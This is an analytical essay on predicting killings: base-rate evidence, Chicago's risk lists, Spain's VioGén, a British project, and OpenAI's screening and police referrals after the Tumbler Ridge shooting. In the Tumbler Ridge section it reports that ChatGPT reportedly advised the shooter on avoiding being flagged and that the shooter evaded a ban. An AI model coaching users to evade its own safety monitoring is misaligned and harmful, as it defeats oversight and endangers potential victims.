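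One difficulty is that whether the evidence would have been different if the prisoner were innocent depends on why he is innocent. If he is innocent because the riot never took place, there would be no 96 per cent to cite. The argument from incentives also seems incomplete. If courts convicted on statistics alone only once a century, this would barely affect anyone's behaviour, but the man from the shed would still have a complaint when they convicted him.

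In *The Disvalue of Knowledge*, the philosopher David Papineau (2021) rejects this whole line of thought, arguing that a concern with knowledge distorts how criminal courts use statistical evidence. If judges reject evidence that is right 96 per cent of the time but accept witnesses who are right 90 per cent of the time, they will convict more innocent people for each guilty one. This strong objection should make courts more sceptical of eyewitnesses. It is less persuasive as a defence of convicting on base rates, because that would mean convicting people for something they could not have avoided by behaving differently.

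Even Papineau's argument would not justify a verdict on what Cole will do. In the prison yard case, the killing has happened, and a clearer recording could show who took part. On Monday, Cole has not killed Marsh, so no evidence could show that he has. A court could truthfully find at most that he intends to, however probable the killing is.

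## How have systems that predict killings performed?

Police forces and researchers already use computers to estimate who will be involved in serious violence. The best-known systems, in Chicago, Spain and Britain, use records such as arrests, injuries and a victim's answers to a questionnaire to estimate how often people with similar records go on to cause or suffer harm. They do not try to find out what anyone intends, so a man with a bad record can get a high score while planning nothing. Cole, with his rifle and his written plan, would get a low score or none if the police had never arrested him.

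Some systems predict victims instead of killers. Telling a man he is likely to be shot does not accuse him of anything, so a mistake does much less harm, at least if it leads only to an offer of help. Chicago has tried both kinds of prediction.

### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

In 2012 the Chicago Police Department began using a series of statistical models to estimate who would become a "party to violence", meaning the victim or the offender in a shooting. The first five versions produced the Strategic Subject List. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) reports that researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology calculated the scores from police records without names, and the department then matched the scores to people. It lists the eight facts the fifth version used about each person: how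 often they had been the victim of a shooting or of a serious assault, their arrests for violence, weapons and drugs, their age at the latest arrest, any gang affiliation, and the trend in their involvement in crime. The score estimated their risk over the next 18 months.

Everyone the police had arrested in the previous four years received a score. By July 2018, 399,412 people had one, in a city of about 2.7 million. The scores might cover a driver arrested for speeding but not someone with a gunshot wound and no arrests.

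Much of what went wrong follows from the phrase "party to violence". An officer could not tell from a high score whether to protect a man or watch him, and having been shot was itself one of the inputs. The department used the scores for both purposes. It used them to help decide whom to refer to a scheme that connected people at risk with social services. Commanders could also use them as one of ten criteria for a programme that sought tougher prosecution of repeat offenders. Under the department's own rules, even people referred for help could face harsher charges if the police arrested them again.

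*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the 2013 pilot, when the list had only 426 names. That early model relied on networks of people whom the police had arrested together. Headquarters sent the names to district commanders and let them decide what to do, so there was no standard treatment to evaluate.

The researchers used propensity score matching, because the 426 had not been chosen at random and comparing them with ordinary Chicagoans would have been useless. They estimated from people's records how likely each person was to end up on the list, then compared those who did with others who had a similar chance but did not. For the city as a whole, they compared the number of homicides with the number expected from the earlier trend.

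The pilot had no visible effect on the city's homicides. People on the list were no more or less likely than the comparison group to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Saunders and her co-authors suggest that some officers may have used the list for leads when investigating shootings. A commentator quoted in Fortune (2016) called the list a "data-driven 'most-wanted' list".

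The arrests could also mean that the list included real shooters. The matching was supposed to rule out a difference in risk between the groups, but it can only balance what the records contain. If the list did help detectives find the right people, that would be worth something to the victims' families, but the purpose of the pilot was to prevent shootings rather than solve them.

In a statement quoted in Fox News' *Chicago police push back on criticism of crime prediction system*, the police objected that the evaluation covered their earliest model and did not test the accuracy of the predictions. Both points were fair. But the Chicago Office of Inspector General later found that nobody inside or outside the department had evaluated versions two to five. The department was already using version five when it made the objection.

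Fortune reported that Hollywood, who co-wrote the evaluation, blamed the failure more on how the police carried out the scheme than on the idea of prediction. He may be right, though better predictions would not have helped much if commanders still did not know what to do with them. Saunders and colleagues also warn that a large improvement in accuracy can be useless in practice. If a new method raised the number of future killers among 100,000 named people from one to six, that would be a 500 per cent improvement, but the police would have to intervene with all 100,000 people to reach the six, and the interventions would have to work.

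A police visit can also put someone in danger. The Verge reported in 2021 that police had gone to the home of Robert McDaniel, a young man with no record of violence, and told him he was on the list. By his account, neighbours saw the visit and concluded he was an informer. He was later shot on two occasions, and he blamed the visit. His case can't show how often this happened. But an audit that checked only whether people on the list were later shot would count McDaniel as a correct prediction, even if the visit led to the shootings.

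### How the list ended

The department shut down the programme on 1 November 2019, a month after its federal grant ran out. Federal grants had provided $3.8 million, and the department had no plan for continuing without them. It did not have a copy of the algorithm, which the university still held. The timing suggests that the loss of funding mattered at least as much as the criticism.

The inspector general's advisory, published two months later, gave better reasons for ending it. Nobody updated the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so staying out of trouble for two years did not lower a person's score. The data for a small number of people were plainly wrong, with missing ages and crimes dated after the person's death. The models also counted arrests regardless of their outcome, so a charge could raise someone's score even if a court had acquitted them.

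Many officers misunderstood the scores. In the fifth version, 16.3 per cent of the people with a score were confirmed gang members. One district commander thought about 95 per cent were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer thought all of them were. An officer who believed that would have taken any score as evidence of gang membership, even the score of a man arrested once for speeding. Staff also told the inspector general that no outside agency could see the scores, but the sheriff's office had access and prosecutors sometimes received them.

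A better computer program would not have fixed most of these problems. Even if the department had retrained its officers, corrected the dates and discounted the acquittals, its score still would not have distinguished victims from offenders.

### Predicting who will be shot

Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, used Chicago police records to predict only the victims of shootings, for a practical reason. In the early 2010s, fewer than half of Chicago's homicides and under 10 per cent of its non-fatal shootings led to an arrest, so a model trained on those arrests would mostly predict whom the police catch. Gunshot victims are much easier to count, because nearly all go to hospital and Illinois requires hospitals to report gunshot wounds.

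The researchers trained their model on the records of almost 644,000 people, with 1,411 facts about each, including the person's arrests and injuries and those of anyone linked to them through an earlier crime. The final test covered 327,181 people who had been arrested at least once, or had reported being a victim at least twice, in the previous 50 months. The model used only what the police knew before April 2018, and the researchers compared its predictions with what happened over the next 18 months.

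| Group | People | Share shot within 18 months | Share of all the city's gunshot victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole city | 2.7 million | 0.2% | 100% |
| Recent contact with the police | 327,181 | 0.9% | 67% |
| Highest predicted risk, larger group | 4,244 | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| Highest predicted risk, smaller group | 500 | 16.6% | 2% |

Of the 500 people at highest predicted risk, 83 were shot within 18 months, about 106 times the rate for the city. That is an impressive result for such a rare event, but the predictive value was only about 17 per cent, since the other 417 people were not shot.

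The model also missed nearly all of the city's gunshot victims, only one in fifty of whom were in the top 500. A third of all victims had too little contact with the police to receive a prediction, and most of the others scored far below the top 500. Even a perfect programme for the 500 would have prevented only 2 per cent of the city's shootings, plus any others that the 500 would have committed.

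Most of the accuracy doesn't require advanced software. The 4,244 people ranked highest by the full model included 486 victims, while the same number ranked highest by an ordinary linear formula using ten facts included 419. A city without data scientists could use the formula to get most of the benefit, and could explain to people why they were on the list.

Heller and her co-authors think their predictions should guide social services, not the police. They estimate that a programme that halved the risk for the top 500 people would be worth up to $190,900 a person. Offering a place to someone who was never in danger would waste it but probably not hurt anybody. Sending officers after the wrong person is more likely to do harm, and in American law a prediction alone may not justify even stopping his car. The model also does not show that its 500 people are likely shooters. People with higher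 scores were more likely to be arrested for a shooting, but the researchers had no record of who actually fired, so they could not tell how well the scores would identify offenders.

### Racial bias

The main complaint about the Chicago list has concerned race. The ACLU of Illinois, a civil liberties group, welcomed the end of databases that listed more than 300,000 people, "disproportionately people of color". The police answered that race was not an input, according to Chicago magazine. That reply is weak because, if officers arrest Black men more readily than white men who behave the same way, the arrests will raise the Black men's scores even if race is not an input. The inspector general noted that the mix of people with scores simply reflected the mix of people the police had arrested.

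Heller and colleagues tested their own model for this problem. Black people appeared in their data four times as often as white people, although each group makes up about a third of the city. Yet the predictions for Black people were right on average, so that among those with a predicted risk of 10 per cent, for example, about 10 per cent were later shot. The only people whose risk the model may have exaggerated were some Hispanic men with high scores. Leaving race out of the data made almost no difference.

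This is good evidence that biased records need not produce inflated predictions, but the result depends on which outcome is predicted. Officers decide whom to arrest, but they have little influence over who arrives at a hospital with a bullet wound. The finding therefore does not show that the Strategic Subject List was free of this bias, because it predicted offenders as well as victims. The finding also does not prove that the newer model is fair to individuals. Predictions can be right on average for a group but rank its members in the wrong order, for instance because the police patrol one Black neighbourhood much more heavily than another.

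A cut-off can also concentrate help on one group. If a city helped only the 4,244 people with the highest scores, nearly all of them would be Black men, most of them young, and almost none would be women. Young Black men in that group really were in the most danger, but women shot by their partners would get almost no help from such a scheme. Black men would benefit most if the city offered jobs to the people selected, but they would also suffer most from its mistakes if it sent extra patrols instead.

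Defenders of prediction argue that choosing people without an algorithm is not neutral. An outreach worker usually decides who gets a place on a programme, and can only choose among people they know and may prefer those who are easiest to help. Heller and her co-authors make this point, and add that without records of how people are chosen now, nobody can say whether the algorithm would be fairer. The argument is convincing for jobs and counselling but less so for police work, where an officer's hunch affects only the few people that officer meets, while a score can affect how police treat someone in every district of the city.

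### Offering work and therapy

*Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomised trial of READI Chicago, a programme that used predictions of this kind. The trial included 2,456 men in five of the city's most violent neighbourhoods. An algorithm closely related to the one that predicts gunshot victims picked some of the men, local outreach workers referred others, and the rest came from prisons and jails. The researchers used a lottery to decide which men to offer a place and which to put in a control group. The programme provided 18 months of subsidised work and cognitive behavioural therapy, in which groups of men examined their own thinking and practised less harmful responses to danger. Taking part was voluntary, and the organisers told the police nothing about the men the algorithm had picked.

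The men referred were in extreme danger. Before the trial, 35 per cent of them had been shot, and they had an average of more than 17 arrests each. Over the next 20 months, there were 11 shooting and homicide victimisations for every 100 men in the control group. Grewal, Kang and colleagues (2025) interviewed about a hundred participants for *Why Might READI Chicago Work to Reduce Gun Violence?*, and many described violence as normal. One, who had lost his brother and several friends to guns, said he was numb to it. Some had been shot and had also sold drugs or belonged to gangs. The Chicago police had reason to think that victims and offenders overlap, even if they were wrong to give both the same score.

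Whether the programme reduced violence is less clear. The researchers had named their main measure in advance, an index that gave equal weight to victimisations from shootings and homicides, arrests for them, and arrests for other serious violence. It showed no statistically significant change. Taken separately, the three parts moved in different directions:

- Arrests for shootings and homicides were 65 per cent lower among participants than among comparable men in the control group, or 2.2 fewer per 100 men.
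- Victimisations from shootings and homicides were 12 per cent lower.
- Arrests for other serious violence were 11 per cent higher.

The last two figures are too imprecise to mean much. The first would be remarkable if it held up. Taken alone, it has a p-value of 0.05, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise about one time in twenty if the programme had no effect. But testing three measures makes it more likely that one will show such a difference by chance, and correcting for that raises the p-value to 0.13. Arrests are also a poor measure of who fires guns in a city where most shooters are never caught.

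Men referred by outreach workers did much better. Their arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79 per cent (corrected p = 0.03) and their victimisations by 43 per cent (corrected p = 0.08). The researchers had planned to compare the referral routes before they saw the results, so they did not find this one by searching through subgroups. I would still want to see it repeated, since it comes from one part of one trial.

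The algorithm and the outreach workers seem to have used different information. At nearly every level of predicted risk, men whom outreach workers had referred were more likely than the others to become involved in gun violence, so the workers probably knew things that were not in the police records. But among the men they referred, violence fell only for those whom the algorithm also rated as high risk. Bhatt and her co-authors conclude that the two methods worked better together than either alone, though they cannot say exactly why.

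They also estimate that the programme saved society between $182,000 and $916,000 per participant, or between 4 and 18 times what it cost. The index showed no change, but it counts a robbery arrest as heavily as a killing. The savings estimate weights each crime by the harm it does, so most of the estimated savings come from the fall in shootings. That seems the more sensible measure for a city choosing between programmes, but it depends on relatively few events and on the dollar value assigned to each.

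Evidence on similar programmes elsewhere is mixed. *Gun Violence Exposure and the Perceived Need to Carry a Firearm* cites an evaluation of Baltimore's Safe Streets that found no lasting fall in shootings across the neighbourhoods the programme served. It also cites a Chicago outreach programme. Participants there were no less likely to be shot, but those who completed the programme were 73 per cent less likely to be arrested for a violent crime. Those who completed it may well have been the participants most ready to change already.

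Of the men offered a place in READI, 55 per cent turned up, which is a respectable figure for people who distrust almost every institution they have dealt with. But voluntary help can't prevent every murder, because a man who has already decided to shoot someone can turn down the job.

### Spain's scores for domestic abuse

Spain's Interior Ministry introduced the VioGén system in 2007 for women who report abuse by a husband, boyfriend or former partner. A police officer goes through 35 questions about the violence, any threats or weapons, the man's jealousy and drug use, and the woman's circumstances. The software then rates the risk of further abuse at one of five levels, from negligible to extreme. The level determines how much protection the police give her, from an occasional phone call to a constant guard.

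Officers can override the rating, but they keep it about 95 per cent of the time, according to officials quoted by the New York Times in July 2024. The software may usually be right, or a busy officer at the end of a long interview may not want to be the person who disagreed with it. People who run a system that relies on officers to catch its mistakes need to know which explanation is correct, and they can't tell from the percentage alone.

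The same newspaper looked at a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom the system had assessed. The system had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. The newspaper described the case of Lobna Hemid, who went to the police after her husband beat her. She received a low rating, and her husband stabbed her to death seven weeks later.

When killings are rare and most women have low ratings, many of the women killed will have had low ratings even if the ratings are informative. By government figures, partners had killed at least 247 women after an assessment, out of about 814,000 reported victims, or 0.03 per cent. That 56 per cent of the women killed had a low or negligible rating therefore doesn't show that the system fails more often than it works. If 85 per cent of all women had received such a rating, a woman with a higher rating was more than four times as likely to be killed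 as one with a lower rating.

The police also act on the ratings, so the 98 don't include any women whom a guard saved. The 55 deaths therefore aren't enough to judge how accurate the ratings were. But they do show that a low rating doesn't justify leaving a woman unprotected, especially since the questions were designed mainly to predict further abuse rather than murder.

The ministry revised the system in early 2025 as VioGén 2. The new version has no negligible level, so every woman who makes a report is now rated at least low risk. Police no longer tell a woman who has just reported an assault that she faces no appreciable risk, and every case gets some follow-up. Removing the level doesn't make the questions any better at identifying the women in most danger.

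VioGén requires no finding that the man is guilty. As with the model that predicts gunshot victims, the danger to the potential victim can justify most of what the police do. If a rating is too high, the woman gets phone calls she did not need. Watching the man more closely is harder to justify, because a mistake then burdens him too, and the only evidence so far may be her account. In an abusive relationship there is often no other witness, so waiting for proof would leave many women without help.

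### Britain's homicide prediction project

In April 2025 the civil liberties organisation Statewatch published documents it had obtained through freedom of information requests about a British scheme. The Ministry of Justice had first called the scheme the "homicide prediction project" and later renamed it "sharing data to improve risk assessment". It aimed to find out whether data from the police and other official bodies could improve predictions of who would kill. Statewatch said the project drew on records of between 100,000 and 500,000 people. The data-sharing agreement covered ethnicity, the age at which a person first came to police attention, and markers for mental health, addiction, self-harm and disability.

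Statewatch believed that some of the people in the data had never been convicted of anything and had gone to the police as victims or for help. The ministry denied this. It said that the project was for research only and used existing data on convicted offenders to understand the risk that people on probation would commit serious violence. It promised to publish a report "in due course".

If the ministry's account is right, much of the alarm was misplaced. Probation officers already have to judge how dangerous the people they supervise are, and they use statistical tools to do it. Testing whether more data would improve those tools harms nobody as long as no one acts on the results, and the test might equally show that the extra data are useless. Supervision after a conviction also has a legal basis that the Chicago police lacked when they scored people they had only arrested.

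But Statewatch also pointed out that the documents mention putting the system into operation later. Its researcher Sofia Lyall argued that a model built on data from institutionally racist police forces would reproduce their discrimination. Work by Heller and her colleagues gives some support to that worry, because a model that predicts killers has to learn from charges and convictions and cannot use hospital records as a check. The health markers raise a different concern. Telling a doctor or a police officer that you are suicidal should not count as evidence that you might murder somebody. If people expected it to, some would stop asking for help. Without a published report, nobody outside the government can tell how many harmless people such a model would flag.

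British ministers have since announced other plans for prediction. In July 2025 the Ministry of Justice described a tool that uses facts such as a prisoner's age and past violence in custody to help staff judge the risk of violence on prison wings. The following month the government offered £4 million for work on a map, due to be running by 2030, that would predict where crime is likely to happen in England and Wales. The prison tool assesses individuals who are already in custody, while the map would cover places without identifying anyone, although people who live in the streets it marks may well see more of the police.

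## What happens when an AI company judges its users' intent?

The systems in Chicago, Spain and Britain worked from people's records and had no information about their plans. A company that runs a chatbot may know little about a user's past, but users tell the chatbot about their quarrels, their fantasies and occasionally their plans. Cole might well have typed his Monday plan into a chat window. If he had used ChatGPT, staff at OpenAI, the American company that makes it, might have read the plan. They would then have had to decide whether he meant it and whether to tell the police.

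### How OpenAI screens conversations

The company set out its process in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a statement from April of that year:

1. Automated systems scan conversations for signs of violence. They include classifiers, which are programs trained to sort text into categories.
2. Trained staff read the flagged conversation in context, along with any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour, because the software may miss intent or nuance.
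3. If the user has seriously broken the rules, OpenAI closes the account and tries to stop the person from opening another. The user can appeal.
4. Staff investigate a small number of cases in more depth, sometimes with advice from mental health experts. They notify the police if they find "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

OpenAI does not refer most of the users it bans for violence to the police. A ban needs much less justification than a referral, because threatening messages break the company's rules whether or not the user means them, while a referral requires a judgement about what the user will do.

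OpenAI has loosened its test for referring users to the police. It previously said that it "may refer" a user if reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", as Al-Sibai reported for the website Futurism. In February 2026 OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had refined its criteria over the previous several months. According to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*, the new criteria better account for users who do not mention the target, means or timing of an attack.

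A target, a means and a time most obviously distinguish a plan from a mood. Cole's plan would have included Marsh, the rifle and Friday. But a careful killer has good reason to leave these details out of a chat, so a test that required them would miss people like Greco, who plan calmly and say little. Without that requirement, reviewers can act on other signs, such as a pattern over several months, but they can also report people who named no target because they had none. The April statement still requires the risk to be imminent, and it does not explain how a reviewer should judge imminence when the user has given no time.

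### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. Mint, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, says that she had described gun violence over several days. Some employees saw her messages as a sign of possible real-world violence and wanted to tell the police, but OpenAI's leaders decided against it. The company banned the account for misuse "in furtherance of violent activities". Castanet's *Eby says it looks like OpenAI could have prevented 'horrific' Tumbler Ridge killings* reports that OpenAI later said it had not identified credible or imminent planning.

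She evaded the ban by using a second account. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), which draws on material from her chat history, reports that she discussed firearms, suicide and fantasies of mass shootings with ChatGPT between June 2025 and February 2026. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026) says an earlier Mother Jones article reported that the chatbot had advised her on how to avoid being flagged. OpenAI says it found the second account only after police had identified her as the killer.

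On 10 February 2026, the Tumbler Ridge shooter, aged 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five children and a staff member at the local secondary school before killing herself. Police said she also wounded 25 people, according to Global News' *OpenAI’s handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*.

OpenAI representatives happened to meet with the provincial government that day and the next, partly to discuss opening an office there. David Eby, then the premier, said they gave no sign of having any concerning information. On 12 February the company asked one of his staff how to contact the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). Later that month it told the federal government that under its new criteria it would have reported the banned account. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in a letter for not alerting the police.

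OpenAI's admission suggests that the old test was too strict, but whoever reread the messages already knew that their writer had killed eight people. A fairer check would mix her messages with those of several hundred other banned users, remove the names, and ask reviewers who did not know the case which users they would report. The new test would look good if the reviewers picked her and only a handful of others, but not if they picked half of the users to find her.

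In June 2025, she may not yet have intended to kill anyone. The attack was eight months away, and a person can fantasise about violence for a long time before deciding to commit it. So the leaders who saw no credible or imminent planning may have been right about that and still wrong to stay silent. Someone who is fantasising about violence may need help, or a check on the guns in the house, well before forming a plan. Requiring violence to be imminent also pushes police intervention towards the last moment, when talking is least likely to be enough, as with Cole.

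The ban did little to protect anyone, because she could open another account, and OpenAI then lost track of her. The failure to find the second account may matter as much as the threshold, since even the looser test cannot help if nobody connects a person's new messages with the old ones.

It is harder to say what the police would have done with a report. Western Standard's *BC NDP government retains counsel to pursue legal action against OpenAI* mentions unanswered questions about earlier police contact with the family over mental health and firearms. If officers already had concerns, a warning from OpenAI might have persuaded them to act. But earlier contact would also mean that the killings happened even though the police knew about some of the danger. The province's attorney general has pointed to the police investigation and a coroner's inquest for answers.

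Marc Miller, a federal minister, called the case "fundamentally a human error", according to Narcity's *Ottawa will wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge before regulating*. The software had flagged the account, and people had chosen not to report it. Gelsen wanted people rather than machines to make such decisions, and people made this one, but they worked for a private company and applied a threshold that neither the public nor the police had set.

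### A duty to warn

On 21 September 2026, British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and Altman in a federal court in San Francisco. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports the main allegation, that OpenAI's review team recommended alerting the RCMP and the company's leaders refused. The province claims that "one telephone call" could have prevented the killings, but no court has tested these allegations.

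The suit makes eight claims, according to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026), a legal briefing researched with an AI model from one of OpenAI's competitors. The central claim relies on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976. In 1969 a student, Prosenjit Poddar, told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out who she was. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They held him briefly, thought he seemed rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

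The court held that when therapists conclude that a patient poses a serious danger of violence, or should have concluded it by the standards of their profession, they must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, they might have to warn the victim, tell the police, or do something else. The university's side objected that therapists cannot predict violence reliably. The court answered that it did not expect perfect predictions, and that this psychologist had predicted the killing.

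British Columbia can similarly argue that if the reviewers concluded that the user was dangerous, OpenAI cannot excuse its silence by saying that danger is hard to predict. But the duty in *Tarasoff* came from the special relationship between a therapist and a patient. A therapist has professional training, may see the patient every week, and can ask what he means, while a reviewer at OpenAI reads a stranger's messages. Sharma notes that no court has applied the duty to an AI company.

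A later Californian case may be an even bigger obstacle. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the county released a boy who had said he would kill some young child in the neighbourhood, and he did so within a day. The state's Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn local parents or the police, because the boy had threatened no identifiable victim. A user who writes about shooting people at a school, without naming anyone, seems closer to that boy than to Poddar. It is hard to see why a threat to any child should morally call for less action than a threat to one woman. The court was partly worried that people would not know what to do with a general warning. That worry applies less to the police, who can visit the person who made the threat.

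The province also argues that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and refer threats and then did this carelessly, a claim that does not depend on a therapist's duty. This seems fairer to a company that chose to monitor its users. But if companies are liable only for dangers their reviewers notice, they can reduce the risk by reviewing less. If they are also liable for dangers they should have noticed, they will have to read far more of what everyone writes.

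*Tarasoff* also casts some doubt on the claim about one telephone call. In that case somebody did call the police, who met Poddar, judged him harmless and let him go.

OpenAI has not yet answered the allegations in detail. It has asked the court to dismiss dozens of similar claims by victims and families, arguing that a court in British Columbia should hear them because most of the witnesses and records are there. The province has since changed government, and CityNews reported that on 19 November 2026 the departing attorney general asked the incoming premier to confirm that the lawsuit would continue.

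### A teenager in Texas and a stalker in Florida

The staff who disagreed about Tumbler Ridge also disagreed about other users. Mint describes a meeting in the summer of 2025 where employees reviewed about ten cases to decide what the company should report. Investigators wanted to notify the police much more often, while the legal team argued for more privacy. OpenAI had reported a high-school student in Tennessee who seemed to be planning a shooting, but it decided not to report a teenager in Texas who had spent hours acting out school shootings with ChatGPT. He had uploaded pictures of himself with a gun and material about his real school, but one insider said he presented the sessions as fantasy.

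Employees know of no violence by the Texas teenager since, but that doesn't prove the company judged him correctly. If one in 50 boys who wrote such things went on to attack a school, 49 of every 50 decisions to stay silent would look fine afterwards, but a policy of silence would be terrible. The same reasoning is a partial defence of OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge, because even a sensible policy will sometimes end in disaster. Each of these cases involves only one person, and judging the threshold would require knowing what happened to everyone who wrote similar things.

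In Florida, OpenAI did report a user to the FBI. A 25-year-old financial analyst had told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and had described plans for a murder-suicide. La Nación's *OpenAI alertó al FBI por un hombre de Florida que usó ChatGPT*, drawing on the Sun Sentinel, reports that the FBI contacted the county sheriff six days before the man's arrest on 29 May 2026. Deputies visited the woman, who had blocked him but saved the threatening messages he kept sending from other numbers.

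On 13 August he pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, threatening in writing to kill or injure someone, and unlawfully using a communications device, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Analyst Sentenced After OpenAI Reported His ChatGPT Plans*. The judge gave him eight years' probation and withheld adjudication, which in Florida means he serves the sentence without a formal conviction. He must wear an electronic monitor for two years, stay away from the woman and from guns, and undergo treatment.

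This looks like a good referral. The woman was afraid of him and had not gone to the police, and he was already committing crimes against her, so the police had reason to step in even if he would never have killed her. But the case does not support the looser test. He had identified his victim, set a deadline and claimed to own guns, so the older, stricter test should have caught him too. His guilty plea also does not show that he would have carried out the murder. Prosecutors charged him with stalking and threats, not with attempted murder, and much of the evidence came from what he had sent to the woman. If he had written only to ChatGPT, he might not have broken a law like England's on threats to kill, since he would not have been trying to frighten anyone.

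### Telling fiction from plans

In its April statement, OpenAI says that people may discuss violence in ways that are "fictional, historical, political, personal, or potentially dangerous", and concedes that the line between benign and harmful uses can be subtle. For example, a novelist, a role-playing gamer and a furious ex-boyfriend may all type the same sentence.

A user's statement that "this is for a story" is weak evidence of intent, because anyone can write it and a person with a real plan has a good reason to. Vivid detail is not much better evidence, since crime writers want it too. Stronger signs of a plan would be that the user named a real person, had bought something needed for the killing, or cared more about whether a method would work than how the scene would read. Even those signs have innocent explanations, since a miserable teenager may well set his revenge fantasy in his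 own school.

Plain statements of intent can also mislead. The Florida man said that he would kill someone and that he had guns, but IBTimes UK's *'If I Can't Have Her, Nobody Can'* reports that, according to his lawyer, he owned no firearms. A sheriff's deputy read the same messages as "rehearsal and planning". The lawyer and the deputy could both be right, since someone can rehearse a murder without having the means to commit it. OpenAI judged in 2025 that the Tumbler Ridge messages contained no credible plan, but their writer went on to kill eight people. Two cases can't show how often this happens, particularly because the police stopped one of the users. But a reviewer who ranked users only by how explicit their threats were would have put these two in the wrong order.

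Reviewers should also consider what the chatbot wrote. In a role play, the user and the software take turns, and either can make the story more violent. ChatGPT reportedly played along with the Texas teenager's scenes for hours. Yet the file that police received in Florida contained the man's messages without the chatbot's replies. A defence lawyer in Brazil has complained that another of OpenAI's referrals also left out the replies. An officer who reads only the user's messages can't tell whether he brought up a killing himself or was answering a question in a game. When OpenAI refers someone, it should send the whole exchange, including the parts that embarrass the company.

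### From about 30 referrals a year to 200 in three months

Mint reported that OpenAI had earlier made roughly 15 to 30 referrals to law enforcement a year. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made "over 200 law enforcement referrals" between July and September, a rate of at least 800 a year, or about 27 to 53 times the earlier one. The comparison is rough because the older figure comes from unnamed sources and the number of users may have changed.

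*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement omitted the number of referrals that led to arrests or charges, the countries involved, and the number of conversations screened. OpenAI also gave no figure for mistakes. Brian Fishman, who is responsible for the company's policy on strategic risks, told a British public inquiry that the referrals concerned credible and imminent attack planning, according to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*. That is the company's own opinion of the people it reported, so it can't be used to check whether the company was right.

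OpenAI said that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news stories as support. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other was about a farmer in Brazil whom police accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. The farmer spent 54 days in custody, then was released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies that he is guilty. The referral may have saved the boy's life, but until a court decides, the case is weak evidence that the system works. It does show that after a referral, a person can be jailed and kept from his child before any verdict.

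The average quality of the referrals matters less for the threshold than the quality of the extra ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers see 10,000 worrying accounts in a year, and that ten belong to people who will attack someone:

| Test | Users referred | Future attackers among them | Share of referrals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 30 | 3 | 10% |
| Looser | 800 | 6 | 0.75% |

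The looser test finds three more of the ten attackers but still misses four, and it reports 767 more harmless people to the police. That may be well worth it if officers mostly offer help and check for weapons, but it may not be if they arrive with guns drawn.

Counting real mistakes would be difficult because nobody knows what a person would have done if the police had not visited. But OpenAI could ask the police what they found, such as a weapon, earlier threats to a real person, someone who was ill, or a writer working on a thriller. The company already publishes exact figures on other matters. For example, its *Trust & transparency* page records 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026. OpenAI has promised a safety report in early 2027, but Rijo notes that it has not committed to any particular measures on referrals.

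### Should the law require companies to report?

Canadian privacy law allows companies to disclose personal information to the authorities if they believe there is a risk of significant harm, but doesn't require it, so each company sets its own threshold, Global News explains. After the shooting, Eby called for a single national threshold. This would treat users the same whichever chatbot they used, and legislators would have to defend it in public. It would also settle arguments like the one inside OpenAI, where people who had to consider the company's interests overruled those who had read the messages. Evan Solomon, the federal minister for AI, complained that officials did not understand "the black box of their enforcement threshold".

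American law already requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material when they find it. That duty is a poor model for reporting users who seem to intend murder, because possessing an abuse image is a crime in itself. Software can also often recognise such an image by matching it against known files, which it cannot do for an intention to kill.

The strongest objection is that companies would report too much. If the law punishes failing to report but not mistaken reports, a cautious lawyer will advise reporting every doubtful case. A YouTube executive told the inquiry into the 2024 murders in Southport, England, that the police would be "inundated" if the site reported all the hate speech it removes (LBC, *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*). Hate speech is a much wider category than threats to kill, and 200 referrals in three months,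 spread over more than one country, would hardly overwhelm the police. But heavy penalties for failing to report could push the number far higher, making useful reports harder to find.

The Southport case also suggests that the problem may be inadequate follow-up rather than too few reports. People had referred the killer to Prevent, the British anti-terrorism programme, three times before he attacked a children's dance class. The authorities did not do enough in response, and the inquiry found that he "could and should have been" stopped.

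Mistaken reports hurt people. According to Mint, OpenAI argued for restraint because unannounced police visits can distress a young person and their family. Robert McDaniel, who survived two shootings in Chicago, blamed both on such a visit. When OpenAI first disclosed its policy, Al-Sibai recorded further worries, including that someone could send the police to an enemy's home by typing threats in that person's name. These are serious objections to sending armed officers because of a chat log, but they are less convincing against a phone call from a trained adviser. A law could specify who responds as well as who reports.

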